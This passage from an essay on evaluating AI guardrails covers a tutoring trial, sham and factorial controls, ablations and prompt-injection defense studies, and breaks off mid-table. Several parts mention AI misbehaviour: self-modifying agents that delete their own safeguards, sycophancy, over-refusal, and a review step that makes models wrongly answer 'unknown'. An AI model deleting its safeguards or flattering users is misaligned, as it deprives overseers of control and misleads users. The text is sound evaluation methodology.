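Researchers have also run a randomized trial of an AI guardrail on a system's users. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The guardrail was meant to protect the students' learning rather than to defend against attackers.

About fifty mathematics classes were split into three groups for four sessions. In every session, students solved practice problems and then took an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, the control group had only textbooks and notes. The other two groups also had a tutor built on GPT-4. One used a plain version called GPT Base, and the other used a guarded version called GPT Tutor. Independent graders marked the work without knowing whose it was.

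| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group average | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +13.7 (48% higher) | −5.4 (17% lower) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +36.1 (127% higher) | −0.4 (not significant) |

Students with the plain tutor did better during practice but worse on the exam than students who had no tutor. With the guarded tutor, the gain during practice was much larger and the harm on the exam almost disappeared.

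The two tutors used the same model and chat window, but their prompts differed in several ways. GPT Base's prompt contained the problem and instructions to help the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor's prompt was roughly ten times as long. It included instructions to give hints but never the full solution, to ask for the student's own work first, and to ignore attempts to override these rules. It also contained material from the school's teachers: the correct solution to each problem, common mistakes, and advice on how to respond to them.

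The teachers' material gave GPT Tutor, the guarded tutor, a large advantage. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They attribute GPT Tutor's higher practice scores to the teachers' material, and one of their analyses supports this. On problems that GPT Base always answered correctly, they estimate that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points and GPT Tutor by 34. GPT Base's errors could therefore account for the whole gap in practice scores, but the problems it got right may have differed in other ways from those it got wrong.

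The exam results suggest that the rule against full solutions mattered too. GPT Base's reasoning errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problem, so wrong answers don't seem to explain the harm. Students with GPT Base mostly just asked for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues think that copying kept them from learning. If so, the rule probably prevented much of the harm. This evidence is indirect, and students also spent 13% more time with GPT Tutor, the kind of difference an attention control would remove.

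The trial shows that GPT Tutor's prompt as a whole led to better results, but not how much the rule and the teachers' material each contributed, because no group received one without the other. Bastani and colleagues use "safeguards" for both together, so their conclusion that the safeguards largely prevented the harm is sound, but it isn't a finding about the rule alone. Two more groups, one whose tutor had only the rule and one whose tutor had only the material, would have separated the effects. With only the material, students might have scored very well in practice but poorly on the exam, because they could have copied answers that were always right.

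### Building a matched control for a guardrail

Most of the methods that clinical trials use to handle bundled treatments have a direct counterpart in guardrail evaluations. To design a capability-matched control, an evaluator lists everything that differs between the defended and undefended systems, then gives the control every item except the safety component.

| What comes with the guardrail | What the control receives | Clinical counterpart |
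|---|---|---|
| A longer prompt | A prompt of the same length on another subject | Placebo |
| An extra model call | A call to the same model without safety instructions | Attention control |
| Lost tasks from false alarms | The same share of runs stopped at random | Active placebo |
| A new backbone | The same new backbone | Add-on design |
| Extra debugging | Equal debugging under the same rules | Strict rules on other care |

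Suppose a 120-word safety prompt warns an agent about hidden instructions and tells it to keep to the user's task. A sham prompt could have 120 words about date formats and polite wording, in the same position and layout. The difference in attack success between the two would measure the effect of the safety prompt's content, apart from its length. But the instruction to keep to the user's task may also help with ordinary work. A second control could omit only the warning to isolate its effect.

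A sham prompt may have effects of its own. Beyer and colleagues left out the system message and found that the mere presence of a prompt can matter. Evaluators should also test the system with no added prompt, and try several sham prompts in case one has an unusual effect. Benign utility gives a rough check on how well the sham matches the safety prompt. If the safety prompt raises benign utility and the sham doesn't, the safety prompt still contains some general help that the sham lacks.

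The control for a second model call should have the same model do an unrelated job in the same place, such as tidying each tool output, as suggested earlier for *PromptArmor*. Rewriting alone may break an attack that depends on exact wording, and this control will measure how often that happens.

The person or model judging the answers should be blinded, seeing them in random order without the system's name. A guardrail's standard refusal message can still reveal which system produced an answer, just as side effects can reveal a drug, so the evaluator can replace every full refusal with the same sentence before judging. Blinding the judge is unnecessary when code checks the outcome, as in AgentDojo. Neutral labels such as "system A" and "system B" also keep the engineers who run the tests from favoring the defended system when they fix faults.

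Evaluators should also keep every run in the analysis. Clinical trials usually analyze patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they never took the treatment, because those who drop out may differ from those who stay. Bastani and colleagues likewise kept five class sessions in their assigned groups even though the sessions did not go as assigned, some because laptops arrived late. If a filter times out on very long inputs, dropping those runs could remove the attacks it handles worst.

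Testing a guardrail against a matched control usually requires a larger sample, just as dismantling studies need more patients, because the difference to detect is smaller. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against the undefended system, 15% against the matched control and 10% against the guardrail. About 30 attacks per system would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the guardrail and no defense. For the same chance of detecting the difference between the guardrail and the matched control, an evaluator would need about 680 per system if each system faced a separate sample of attacks. With a typical jailbreak collection of 100 to 500 prompts, the evaluator could easily find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the safety component did nothing.

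### Identical reruns and adaptive attackers

Clinical trials randomize patients to make the treatment groups alike, because a patient who has recovered can't go back and try the other treatment from the same starting point. Guardrail evaluators don't need randomization for this purpose, since they can reset a model and give every version the same prompts. They still have to repeat runs because a model's answers vary.

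Using the same attacks on every version also reduces the number of attacks needed. In the example above, about 155 would be enough if every attack that beat the guardrail also beat the matched control. If chance variation caused some attacks to beat only the guardrail, so that one attack in ten had different outcomes on the two systems, the number would be about 310. Adding the two missing groups to the tutoring trial would have required more classes of students, but adding a control condition to a guardrail test requires only more computation.

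Attackers are harder to deal with than diseases because they can deliberately look for a guardrail's weak points and change tactics, whereas bacteria can only evolve resistance to a treatment. Wang and colleagues' DataFilter, for example, stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on AgentDojo but usually failed against an attacker who knew about it. Even a well-matched comparison on fixed attacks measures protection only against those attacks.

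When attackers adapt, each version of the system faces different attacks, so evaluators have to match the attackers' effort instead of their prompts. Each version, including the control, should face the same kind of attacker, with the same number of attempts and an equally full description of the system. Reusing attacks tuned to the undefended system would make the guardrail look stronger than it is, and reusing attacks tuned to the guardrail could make the control look stronger than it is.

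Blinding also has a different role in guardrail evaluations. Hiding the defense from attackers keeps their behavior the same across versions, which helps an evaluator find out how a guardrail works. But attackers can learn about a released system's defenses by probing them, so an evaluator who wants to know how safe the system will be in use also has to test it against attackers who know its defenses.

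## How does a factorial experiment separate the parts of a defense?

A matched control measures a safety component's effect in only one setting. For example, if the control and the defended system both reason at length, comparing them doesn't show what a safety rule would do for a model that reasons less. A factorial experiment avoids this limitation by testing every combination of the parts. Statisticians call each part a factor and its settings, such as "on" and "off", its levels.

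### A two-by-two example

Suppose a developer tests all four combinations of a safety rule and extra reasoning, with these invented results:

| | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 60% |
| Extra reasoning only | 25% | 72% |
| Safety rule only | 30% | 59% |
| Both | 17% | 71% |

A before-and-after report would compare only the first and last rows, so the defense would seem to make the system 23 points safer and 11 points more useful.

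With the two middle rows, an evaluator can measure each part separately. A simple effect is the effect of one part while the other stays fixed. For attack success, the rule has two:

rule without extra reasoning = y(rule) − y(neither) = 30 − 40 = −10

rule with extra reasoning = y(both) − y(reasoning) = 17 − 25 = −8

The rule's main effect is the average of the two, and the interaction is the difference between them:

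main effect = ½ [(−10) + (−8)] = −9

interaction = (−8) − (−10) = +2

Extra reasoning has simple effects of −15 and −13 and a main effect of −14. The interaction is again +2, because it is calculated from the same four numbers.

The rule lowers benign utility by one point and reasoning raises it by 12, whether or not the other part is present, so the interaction is zero. The rule itself cuts attack success by 8 to 10 points, but reasoning provides most of the safety gain and all of the utility gain.

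Because of the interaction, the rule's share of the 23 points depends on the order in which the developer adds the parts. The rule removes 10 points if it is added first and 8 if it is added last. A part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is its average contribution over every possible order. With two parts, the Shapley values equal the main effects, so the rule accounts for 9 points and reasoning for 14. With three or more parts, the Shapley values still add up to the total change, but the main effects may not.

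### How the scale affects an interaction

In percentage points, the rule helps less alongside extra reasoning (8 against 10). On the logit scale, which measures log-odds, it helps slightly more (0.49 against 0.44). It also helps more in relative terms, since it stops 32% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when reasoning is on and 25% when it is off. Each scale implies a different prediction for the two parts together if they don't interact:

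| Scale | Predicted attack success with both parts | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15.0% | 17% |
| Log-odds | 17.6% | 17% |
| Ratios | 18.8% | 17% |

Percentage points are suited to deployment decisions because they reflect how many attacks get through. Ratios are better for testing whether two layers of defense fail independently. In the example, the two parts together do slightly better than independent layers would. If evaluators publish all four rates, readers can calculate the interaction on any scale.

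If a component helps in one setting and does harm in another, the interaction appears on every measurement scale. *NRT-Bench* (2026) reports such an interaction between guardrails and models. It tests language models as control-room operators against attackers who talk to them over several turns. Turning on the full set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same setting. The paper suggests that the guardrails react only to structured outputs such as action requests, and that Haiku more often put harmful content into ordinary prose. The average effect across the two models, a reduction of about 3.5 points, is not close to the effect on either one.

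A factor can also be a feature of the attack. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes a two-by-two experiment on messages between agents, which varies the strength of a message's security label and whether the attacker has added a forged label. The interaction measures how much of the strong label's benefit the forgery cancels.

### Sample size for an interaction

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. Suppose each of the four systems faces its own n attacks, and the result of a single attack has standard deviation σ. The attack success rate of each system then has variance σ²/n. Both effects combine all four rates, but the main effect includes a factor of one half:

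main effect = ½ [y(both) − y(reasoning) + y(rule) − y(neither)], with variance ¼ × 4σ²/n = σ²/n

interaction = y(both) − y(reasoning) − y(rule) + y(neither), with variance 4σ²/n

Taking the square roots of the variances gives a standard error of σ/√n for a main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. Halving a standard error requires four times as much data. An interaction as large as a main effect therefore requires four times as many attacks for the same chance of detection, and an interaction half as large as the main effect requires sixteen times as many.

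In the example, an 80% chance of detecting the rule's nine-point main effect requires about 190 attacks per system, and the same chance of detecting the two-point interaction requires about 15,300. With 500 attacks per system, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about −6 to +10 points, so a non-significant interaction would be weak evidence that the parts work independently.

For main effects, though, a factorial experiment needs only half as many runs as two separate experiments with the same precision, each with its own control group, because every run counts towards both effects. Clinical researchers use factorial trials for the same reason, but a trial sized for main effects is usually too small to detect interactions, as *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) points out.

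### Reusing the same prompts

Giving all four systems the same attacks reduces these numbers, as it does in a test against a matched control. If the results of every pair of systems have the same correlation ρ, the variances of the main effect and the interaction are both multiplied by 1 − ρ.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against an undefended model, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62. If results from all four systems were that correlated, detecting a two-point interaction would take about 5,800 attacks instead of 15,300, which is still far more than the usual jailbreak collection contains. Reusing the same attacks across systems reduces the standard errors of the interaction and the main effect by the same proportion, so the interaction's standard error remains twice as large.

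Repeating each attack several times is less useful than adding different attacks. Repetition averages out chance variation in the model's answers, but 500 attacks run four times are still 500 different attacks.

### Three factors, one of which does nothing

*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for factorial experiments on AI systems made of interchangeable parts, which can include guardrails. The paper tests the software on a system that answers questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The factors were three models, three ways of retrieving evidence, and a final step that did nothing whether it was on or off. Each of the 18 combinations answered 50 questions, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 2.

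| Average score | No evidence | Best retrieval method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (smallest model) | 0.36 | 1.59 | +1.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b (largest model) | 1.13 | 1.78 | +0.65 |

Retrieval helped the smallest model almost twice as much as the largest, and the interaction between retrieval and model was significant (p = 0.002). Testing retrieval with only one of the models would not have revealed this difference. The largest model had less room to improve because it was closer to the maximum score of 2, but there was also an interaction in a log-odds analysis. The software warned that the p-values might be unstable, though the differences in the table are large.

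The final step works like a placebo, so turning it on or off should not affect scores. The difference was only 0.02 (p = 0.68). If the step had seemed to matter, Lukassen and colleagues would have known that something was wrong with the experiment. They also shuffled the scores at random 500 times, and the software reported false effects 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. A guardrail evaluator could likewise add a switch that does nothing, though this would double the number of combinations.

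### All combinations of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers often add to agents: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-review. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA and scored the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Over ten random seeds, the agent with only tools averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five components averaged 0.177 (p = 0.023).

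Liu reran ten of the larger combinations that included tools, using the same ten seeds. All ten averaged lower than tools alone, and six of the differences were significant before correction for multiple tests. Removing a component can therefore improve an agent. If a developer added a filter and removed a memory module that hurt performance in the same release, benign utility could rise and evaluators might attribute the gain to the filter.

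Some of the components also interacted. These are the scores for four of the combinations:

| | First seed | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools and self-review | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, reasoning and self-review | 0.271 | 0.220 |

With the first seed, reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when self-review was off and raised it by 0.059 when self-review was on, an interaction of +0.126. Over ten seeds, the interaction was only +0.045. In an experiment with 32 combinations and many possible interactions, the largest interactions in a single run are likely to be partly luck.

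Liu found that a model with only main effects explained 91.6% of the variation between the 32 scores, and that adding interactions between pairs made its predictions worse. Liu concludes that the components' effects mostly add up. The published scores support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because tools alone account for about 86% of the variation. The main effects of the other four components explain only about two fifths of the rest, and interactions and noise account for what is left.

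A factorial experiment can separate only the parts that the researcher varies separately, and the tools factor changed more than access to tools. The instructions for using tools also told the agent how to submit its final answer, and agents without tools didn't receive them. Liu acknowledges that this partly explains those agents' scores, which averaged 0.043.

Liu also compared real components with meaningless text of the same length. Agents with two real components scored 0.198, and agents with padding scored 0.031. Liu takes this as evidence that interference comes from the components' content, not the prompt's length. But the padded agents did about as badly as agents without tools, so the padding probably replaced the tool instructions too. A better control would keep the tools and pad only the rest. If agents in that control also scored below agents with tools alone, length would explain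 part of the harm.

The best combination varied with the task and the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, tools with reasoning and self-review got 43% right, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone. On HotpotQA, adding self-review to tools helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while every combination tried on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Each result comes from a single seed.

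### Testing only some of the combinations

Each additional on-off part doubles the number of combinations, so a full factorial experiment on Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards would need 128. Their experiment illustrates the risk of measuring parts separately. Predictions based on each safeguard's own results underestimated how often attacks succeeded against the full set in every comparison precise enough to tell.

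*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) measures families of defenses separately and notes that this can miss interactions between them. For example, a refusal filter may perform better when a limit on the number of requests stops attackers from retrying. When there are many defenses, the paper suggests a fractional factorial design as a next step, which tests a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

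Leaving out combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem called aliasing. In an invented example, a defense has a safety rule, extra reasoning and a filter. The evaluator tests only four of the eight combinations:

| Combination | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Rule only | 40% |
| Reasoning only | 30% |
| Filter only | 20% |
| All three | 18% |

Suppose the rule actually does nothing, so attack success would also be 40% with no defense. The evaluator estimates the rule's main effect by comparing the two systems that have it with the two that don't:

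½ (40 + 18) − ½ (30 + 20) = 29 − 25 = +4

The interaction between the reasoning and the filter causes the four-point increase in attack success that seems to come from the rule. The reasoning and the filter stop many of the same attacks, so together they achieve less than their separate effects suggest. In these four systems, the rule is on exactly when the reasoning and the filter are both on or both off, so the evaluator can't distinguish the rule's effect from their interaction. If the reasoning and the filter strengthened each other instead, the useless rule would look helpful.

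Repeating the four tests would give the same +4 with more precision. Testing the other four combinations would give −4, and averaging the two estimates gives the correct answer, zero.

With more factors, a well-chosen fraction of the combinations can restrict aliasing to effects that are likely to be small. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to a small language model: an attention gate (G), a different training algorithm (M), extra normalization (S), expert layers (E) and a hybrid form of attention (H). Each combination had two training runs with different random seeds.

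To choose the 16, Sengupta coded each change as +1 when on and −1 when off, and kept the combinations whose five codes multiply to +1. These are the combinations with one, three or five changes on. In all of them,

x(G) = x(M) × x(S) × x(E) × x(H)

The gate's main effect is therefore aliased with the interaction of the other four changes, and each two-change interaction is aliased with the interaction of the other three. The design works well if interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

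Sengupta measured how each change affected loss, a prediction error score for which lower is better. The average effects were −0.098 for expert layers, −0.051 for the training algorithm, −0.037 for hybrid attention, −0.019 for normalization and +0.002 for the gate, with a margin of error of about ±0.004. In the largest interaction, one component changed another's benefit by about 0.024. Sengupta reports this as 0.012 because the ±1 coding halves the difference between a component's effects with and without the other. The coding also halves the standard error, so it doesn't change how much data is needed to detect an interaction.

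The second seed improved the estimate of noise. With only one run per combination, Sengupta had estimated noise from the spread of the effects, which made it look about six times larger than it was, so only the three largest effects stood out. With the repeated runs, the benefit of normalization and several small interactions stood out too.

Testing one change at a time would have been misleading about the gate. Adding it alone to the plain model lowered loss by 0.019, as much as normalization did on average, but its average effect across the 16 combinations was almost zero. The estimated interactions between pairs don't explain this, because they imply that the gate alone would change loss by about +0.001. The observed and implied effects differ by roughly four standard errors by Sengupta's estimate of noise, although the comparison depends on a single run of the plain model, so some of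 the higher-order interactions that the design treats as negligible may matter.

This is a particular concern for guardrails because a safety rule may work only when several other conditions hold. The rule in McDonald and colleagues' experiments, for example, needed both a robust model and an answer that followed it. If a fractional design leaves out the undefended system or the full defense, the evaluator should at least add them.

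### A factorial study of safety scores

The largest of these experiments tested scaffolds, the programs that organize a model's calls and prompts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested every combination of six models and four configurations on the same 2,617 questions, for a total of 62,808 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the ability to refuse only harmful requests. Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, but later added a model and replaced the sycophancy questions.

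Gringras's original version, from February 2026, analyzed all 62,808 answers. The October revision excluded 2,696 of them, mainly because a different Gemini model had answered 2,000 of the sycophancy questions. The results below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and simple tools | 75.1% |
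| Critic | A second call reviews the answer for safety and accuracy | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Separate calls answer parts of the question, and a final call combines them | 68.6% |

For ReAct and the critic, the average change was within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance, which is stronger evidence of little or no effect than a non-significant difference would be. Map-reduce lowered the safety rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

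Reusing the questions made these estimates more precise. The interval for ReAct's effect is 1.0 point wide, but it would have been about 1.9 points wide if all the answers had been independent. Getting the narrower interval from independent answers would have taken almost four times as many answers. Reusing the questions helped much less for map-reduce, where the interval is 1.7 points wide instead of 2.0, because map-reduce changed many more of the answers.

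### A change of question format

Besides dividing up the work, map-reduce unintentionally changed the format of the questions. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, but the prompts for the parts rarely included the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts for the parts.

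To measure how much this mattered, Gringras restored the options to those calls and retested five models on 200 questions each. The models gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 when asked directly, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss overall. The recovery ranged from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4.

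Most of the apparent safety loss on these questions disappeared when the options were restored. In February, Gringras attributed 40% to 89% of the loss to the format and wrote in a blog post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The October revision no longer divides the loss this way. Restoring the options also added an instruction to consider them, so the format alone may not explain the recovery. The remaining loss could have several causes.

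A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Safety scores were higher on the open-ended versions, by 19.6 points for sycophancy and 4.8 for social bias. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps could come from the format, the scoring method, or both. The 4.8-point gap is a revised figure; the February post gave it as 16.2.

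### Different effects on different models

The average effect of map-reduce was also a poor guide to its effect on any one model. The table gives the change from a direct call, in percentage points:

| Model | All benchmarks | Sycophancy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | Not available |
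| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy questions, the average change was +0.4 points, but the effects on Opus and Llama 4 differed by 35.6 points. Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49% to 32%. Llama 4 started at 11%, so it had far more room to improve than to get worse. Gringras had built most of the test software with Opus, which might have favored Opus when it answered directly. Excluding Opus changed map-reduce's average effect across all benchmarks from −7.3 to −5.6 points.

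The critic is the configuration most like a guardrail, and its small average effect also combines gains and losses. It raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 points and accuracy on the misconception questions by 4.1. On social-bias questions, however, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. This suggests that the critic made models more likely to say that the answer was unknown, which is a change in strictness more than in the ability to tell whether the passage contains the answer.

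Gringras then varied the review instructions while keeping the number of calls the same. With minimal instructions, the extra calls changed accuracy on the social-bias questions by less than four points for every model. With strong instructions to look for bias, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. When the passage contained the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The instructions therefore caused most of the harm.

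On the misconception questions, the extra calls sometimes helped by themselves. Llama 4's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 79.3% when the review process included hardly any instructions about misconceptions, and to 87.7% when it included strong instructions to look for them. More than half of the 18.7-point gain therefore came without the strong instructions.

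## What can an ablation study show, and where does it mislead?

Every added part doubles the size of a full factorial experiment, so most researchers run an ablation study instead, which needs only about one version of the system per part. Strictly speaking, an ablation removes or disables one part of a system to see what changes. Researchers also use the word for other experiments designed to answer different questions.

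### Removing, adding and replacing parts

| Experiment | What researchers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Take one part at a time out of the full system | What would the finished system lose without this part? |
| Cumulative addition | Start with no parts and add them one after another | What does this part add to the ones before it? |
| Substitution | Keep the part in place but replace its output with something inert, such as a fixed verdict | How much do the part's own decisions matter? |

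Removal and cumulative addition give the same answer when the parts' effects simply add up, but not when the parts overlap. In an invented example, attacks succeed 40% of the time with no defense, 12% of the time with either of two filters, and 10% of the time with both. This is how many of the 30 points each method credits to each filter:

| Method | Filter A | Filter B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
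| Remove one at a time | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Add A, then B | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Add B, then A | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The two filters stop mostly the same attacks, so removing either one alone has little effect. A developer who saw only the removal results might drop both. Adding the filters one after the other accounts for all 30 points, but nearly all of them are attributed to whichever filter is added first.

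Parts that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Suppose a monitor raises flags and a separate program halts the agent whenever a flag appears. Removing either one eliminates the whole benefit, so adding the two losses gives twice the benefit that the parts provide together.

Redundancy also occurs inside neural networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes removing units from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Removing one pair of units made the network misclassify more than half the images of one digit, although it classified those images correctly when it lost only one unit of the pair.

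*Masked Erosion* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that modify themselves and can delete their own safeguards. An audit found new harm after 14 of 18 deletions that left the agent exposed, but after only 2 of 29 deletions where another safeguard covered the gap. Safeguards that were interchangeable for a DeepSeek model were not for a weaker model, which relied mainly on one of them. An ablation on one model can therefore make a safeguard look redundant when it matters for another.

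The choice of method also affects how harmful a part seems. In Liu's experiment with five agent components, removing the planning instructions from the full agent raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 18 points, from 24% to 42%. Planning lowered accuracy by only 5.7 points when its effect was averaged over every order of adding the components. Both results come from a single run of 100 questions, but they show how much a part's apparent effect can depend on what else is present. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes a benchmark that calculates such averages for agent modules. The benchmark has to test every combination of default and replacement modules, so it loses the main advantage of an ablation, which is that it needs few tests.

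### When removing a part changes something else

Removing a part can also change how the rest of the system works. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show this with BARBICAN, their own group's guardrail for AI agents' tool calls. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send uncertain inputs to a small classifier called the arbitrator. The system blocks anything still unresolved.

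The researchers ran BARBICAN on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The arbitrator received 7,453 of the prompts, 97% of which were attacks. The researchers then disabled the arbitrator in several ways and counted how many of the system's decisions changed.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Removed, with its inputs treated as allowed | 674 |
| Removed, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
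| Removed, with the system's own fallback rule | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "malicious" | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "harmless" | 140 |

With the first kind of removal, the share of attacks caught fell from 80.7% to 75.3%, and in a conventional ablation those 5.4 points would count as the arbitrator's contribution. But this removal also took the uncertain inputs out of review, so the rule that blocks unresolved cases no longer applied to them. Holding the verdict fixed leaves that rule in place and measures only the effect of the arbitrator's answers.

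The two fixed verdicts led to different outcomes for only 152 inputs, all of them attacks. Even a perfect classifier in the arbitrator's position could therefore do no better than one that always answered "malicious".

Two further tests support this. Repairing a fault in the arbitrator made it much better at telling attacks from harmless inputs, but the share of attacks caught fell slightly, to 80.3%. Replacing the arbitrator with a stronger classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, changed only 16 decisions. The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions when the researchers put it in an earlier stage, where it helped determine which inputs reached the arbitrator.

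Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also reviewed 19 layered defenses against prompt injection. The papers on 16 of them measured each part's contribution by removing or isolating it, but none replaced a part's verdict with a constant. Only one fully explained what happened to the inputs of a removed part.

Removing a part after training causes a related problem. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) studied networks that label each position in a DNA sequence, including blocks that let the network use information from more distant positions. Removing these blocks from a trained network reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much on simulated genomes as training a new network without them did, and 16.1 times as much on real genomes. The blocks also contained layers that passed a summary of the whole sequence to every position, and removing the blocks cut off part of that summary. In networks without such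 a summary, the two methods reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount.

An agent trained with a filter in place may come to depend on filtered text, so switching the filter off afterwards could exaggerate the filter's value. A fairer comparison would use an agent trained without the filter.

Substitution has its own difficulty, because the result depends on what replaces the component. Evaluators can replace a classifier's output with a fixed verdict, and testing both "always allow" and "always block" shows the most that the classifier's verdicts can change the result. A safety prompt produces no verdict, so they have to replace it with neutral text, as in a sham control.

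### Two cases of misplaced credit

An ablation tests only the parts that researchers think of removing. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, this led many researchers to credit the wrong part of a popular method called PPO. PPO and its predecessor, TRPO, both try to keep each training step from changing the program's behavior too much, and PPO does so with a technique called clipping. PPO usually earned higher rewards than TRPO, and many researchers wrongly attributed this to clipping.

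Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine smaller changes in the standard PPO code that its paper barely described or left out. Examples are rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The researchers trained simulated robots to move with both methods, with and without such changes. These are the average rewards, each from at least 80 trained programs:

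| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the code changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Walker2d, PPO scored 501 higher than TRPO. Splitting that difference as in the two-by-two example attributes 408 to the code changes and 93 to the choice of method. On Hopper, the split is 397 and 73. On Humanoid, it is 288 and −68, so PPO's whole advantage there came from the code changes.

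The comparison may slightly favor TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best mix of code changes for TRPO but used the standard mix for PPO. They also tested PPO without clipping, again with the best mix they found. This version scored about the same as standard PPO on Humanoid (831 compared with 806) but clearly lower on Walker2d (2,867 compared with 3,292). Clipping may therefore help on some tasks, but it doesn't explain most of PPO's advantage.

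Researchers made a similar mistake with adversarial training, in which an image classifier learns from pictures altered to fool it. Several newer methods seemed to produce much more robust classifiers than the basic one. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that training for too long made classifiers less robust. The table gives error rates on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for the basic method and for TRADES, one of the best newer methods.

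| | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

The published error rate for TRADES, 43.4%, came from a version saved near its best point in training. TRADES and a basic classifier are within about a point of each other at the same stage of training, but TRADES seems eight points better when its saved version is compared with the basic classifier at the end of training. With the same architecture and attack as in the TRADES paper, the basic method had an error rate of 42.3%, slightly better than the published figure. Rice and colleagues conclude that stopping training early can match the gains of virtually all the recent methods.

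They used the test images to choose the best point to stop training, which could make the basic method look better than it was. To check this, they trained a smaller network and chose its stopping point with 1,000 separate images. Its error rate was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% at its best point on the test images. The one clear exception to their conclusion was training on many extra images, which lowered the smaller network's error rate to 40.2%. That gain also depended on when training stopped, since the error rate averaged 47.1% at the end.

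Guardrail developers could make the same mistake by comparing the best of many versions of a defended system with a single untuned baseline. Removing the guardrail's listed parts one at a time would not reveal the mistake unless the developers also chose the baseline from as many versions.

### A guardrail that also edits

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, present a guardrail whose safety work is hard to separate from its other work. DeepResearchGuard protects agents that plan a research task, search the web and write a long report. It has four guards, each a language model with its own instructions:

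- **Input guard.** It stops dangerous queries and rewrites flawed ones.
- **Plan guard.** It stops unsafe plans and repairs weak ones, for example by adding missing steps.
- **Research guard.** It flags malicious sources and rates every source for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. The report writer receives these ratings.
- **Output guard.** It blocks dangerous reports and edits those with smaller problems.

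The researchers tested five backbones with and without the guards, using o4-mini as the guard model for all five. The defense success rate is the share of risky queries handled correctly.

| Backbone | Defense success without and with guards | Over-refusal without and with guards |
|---|---|---|
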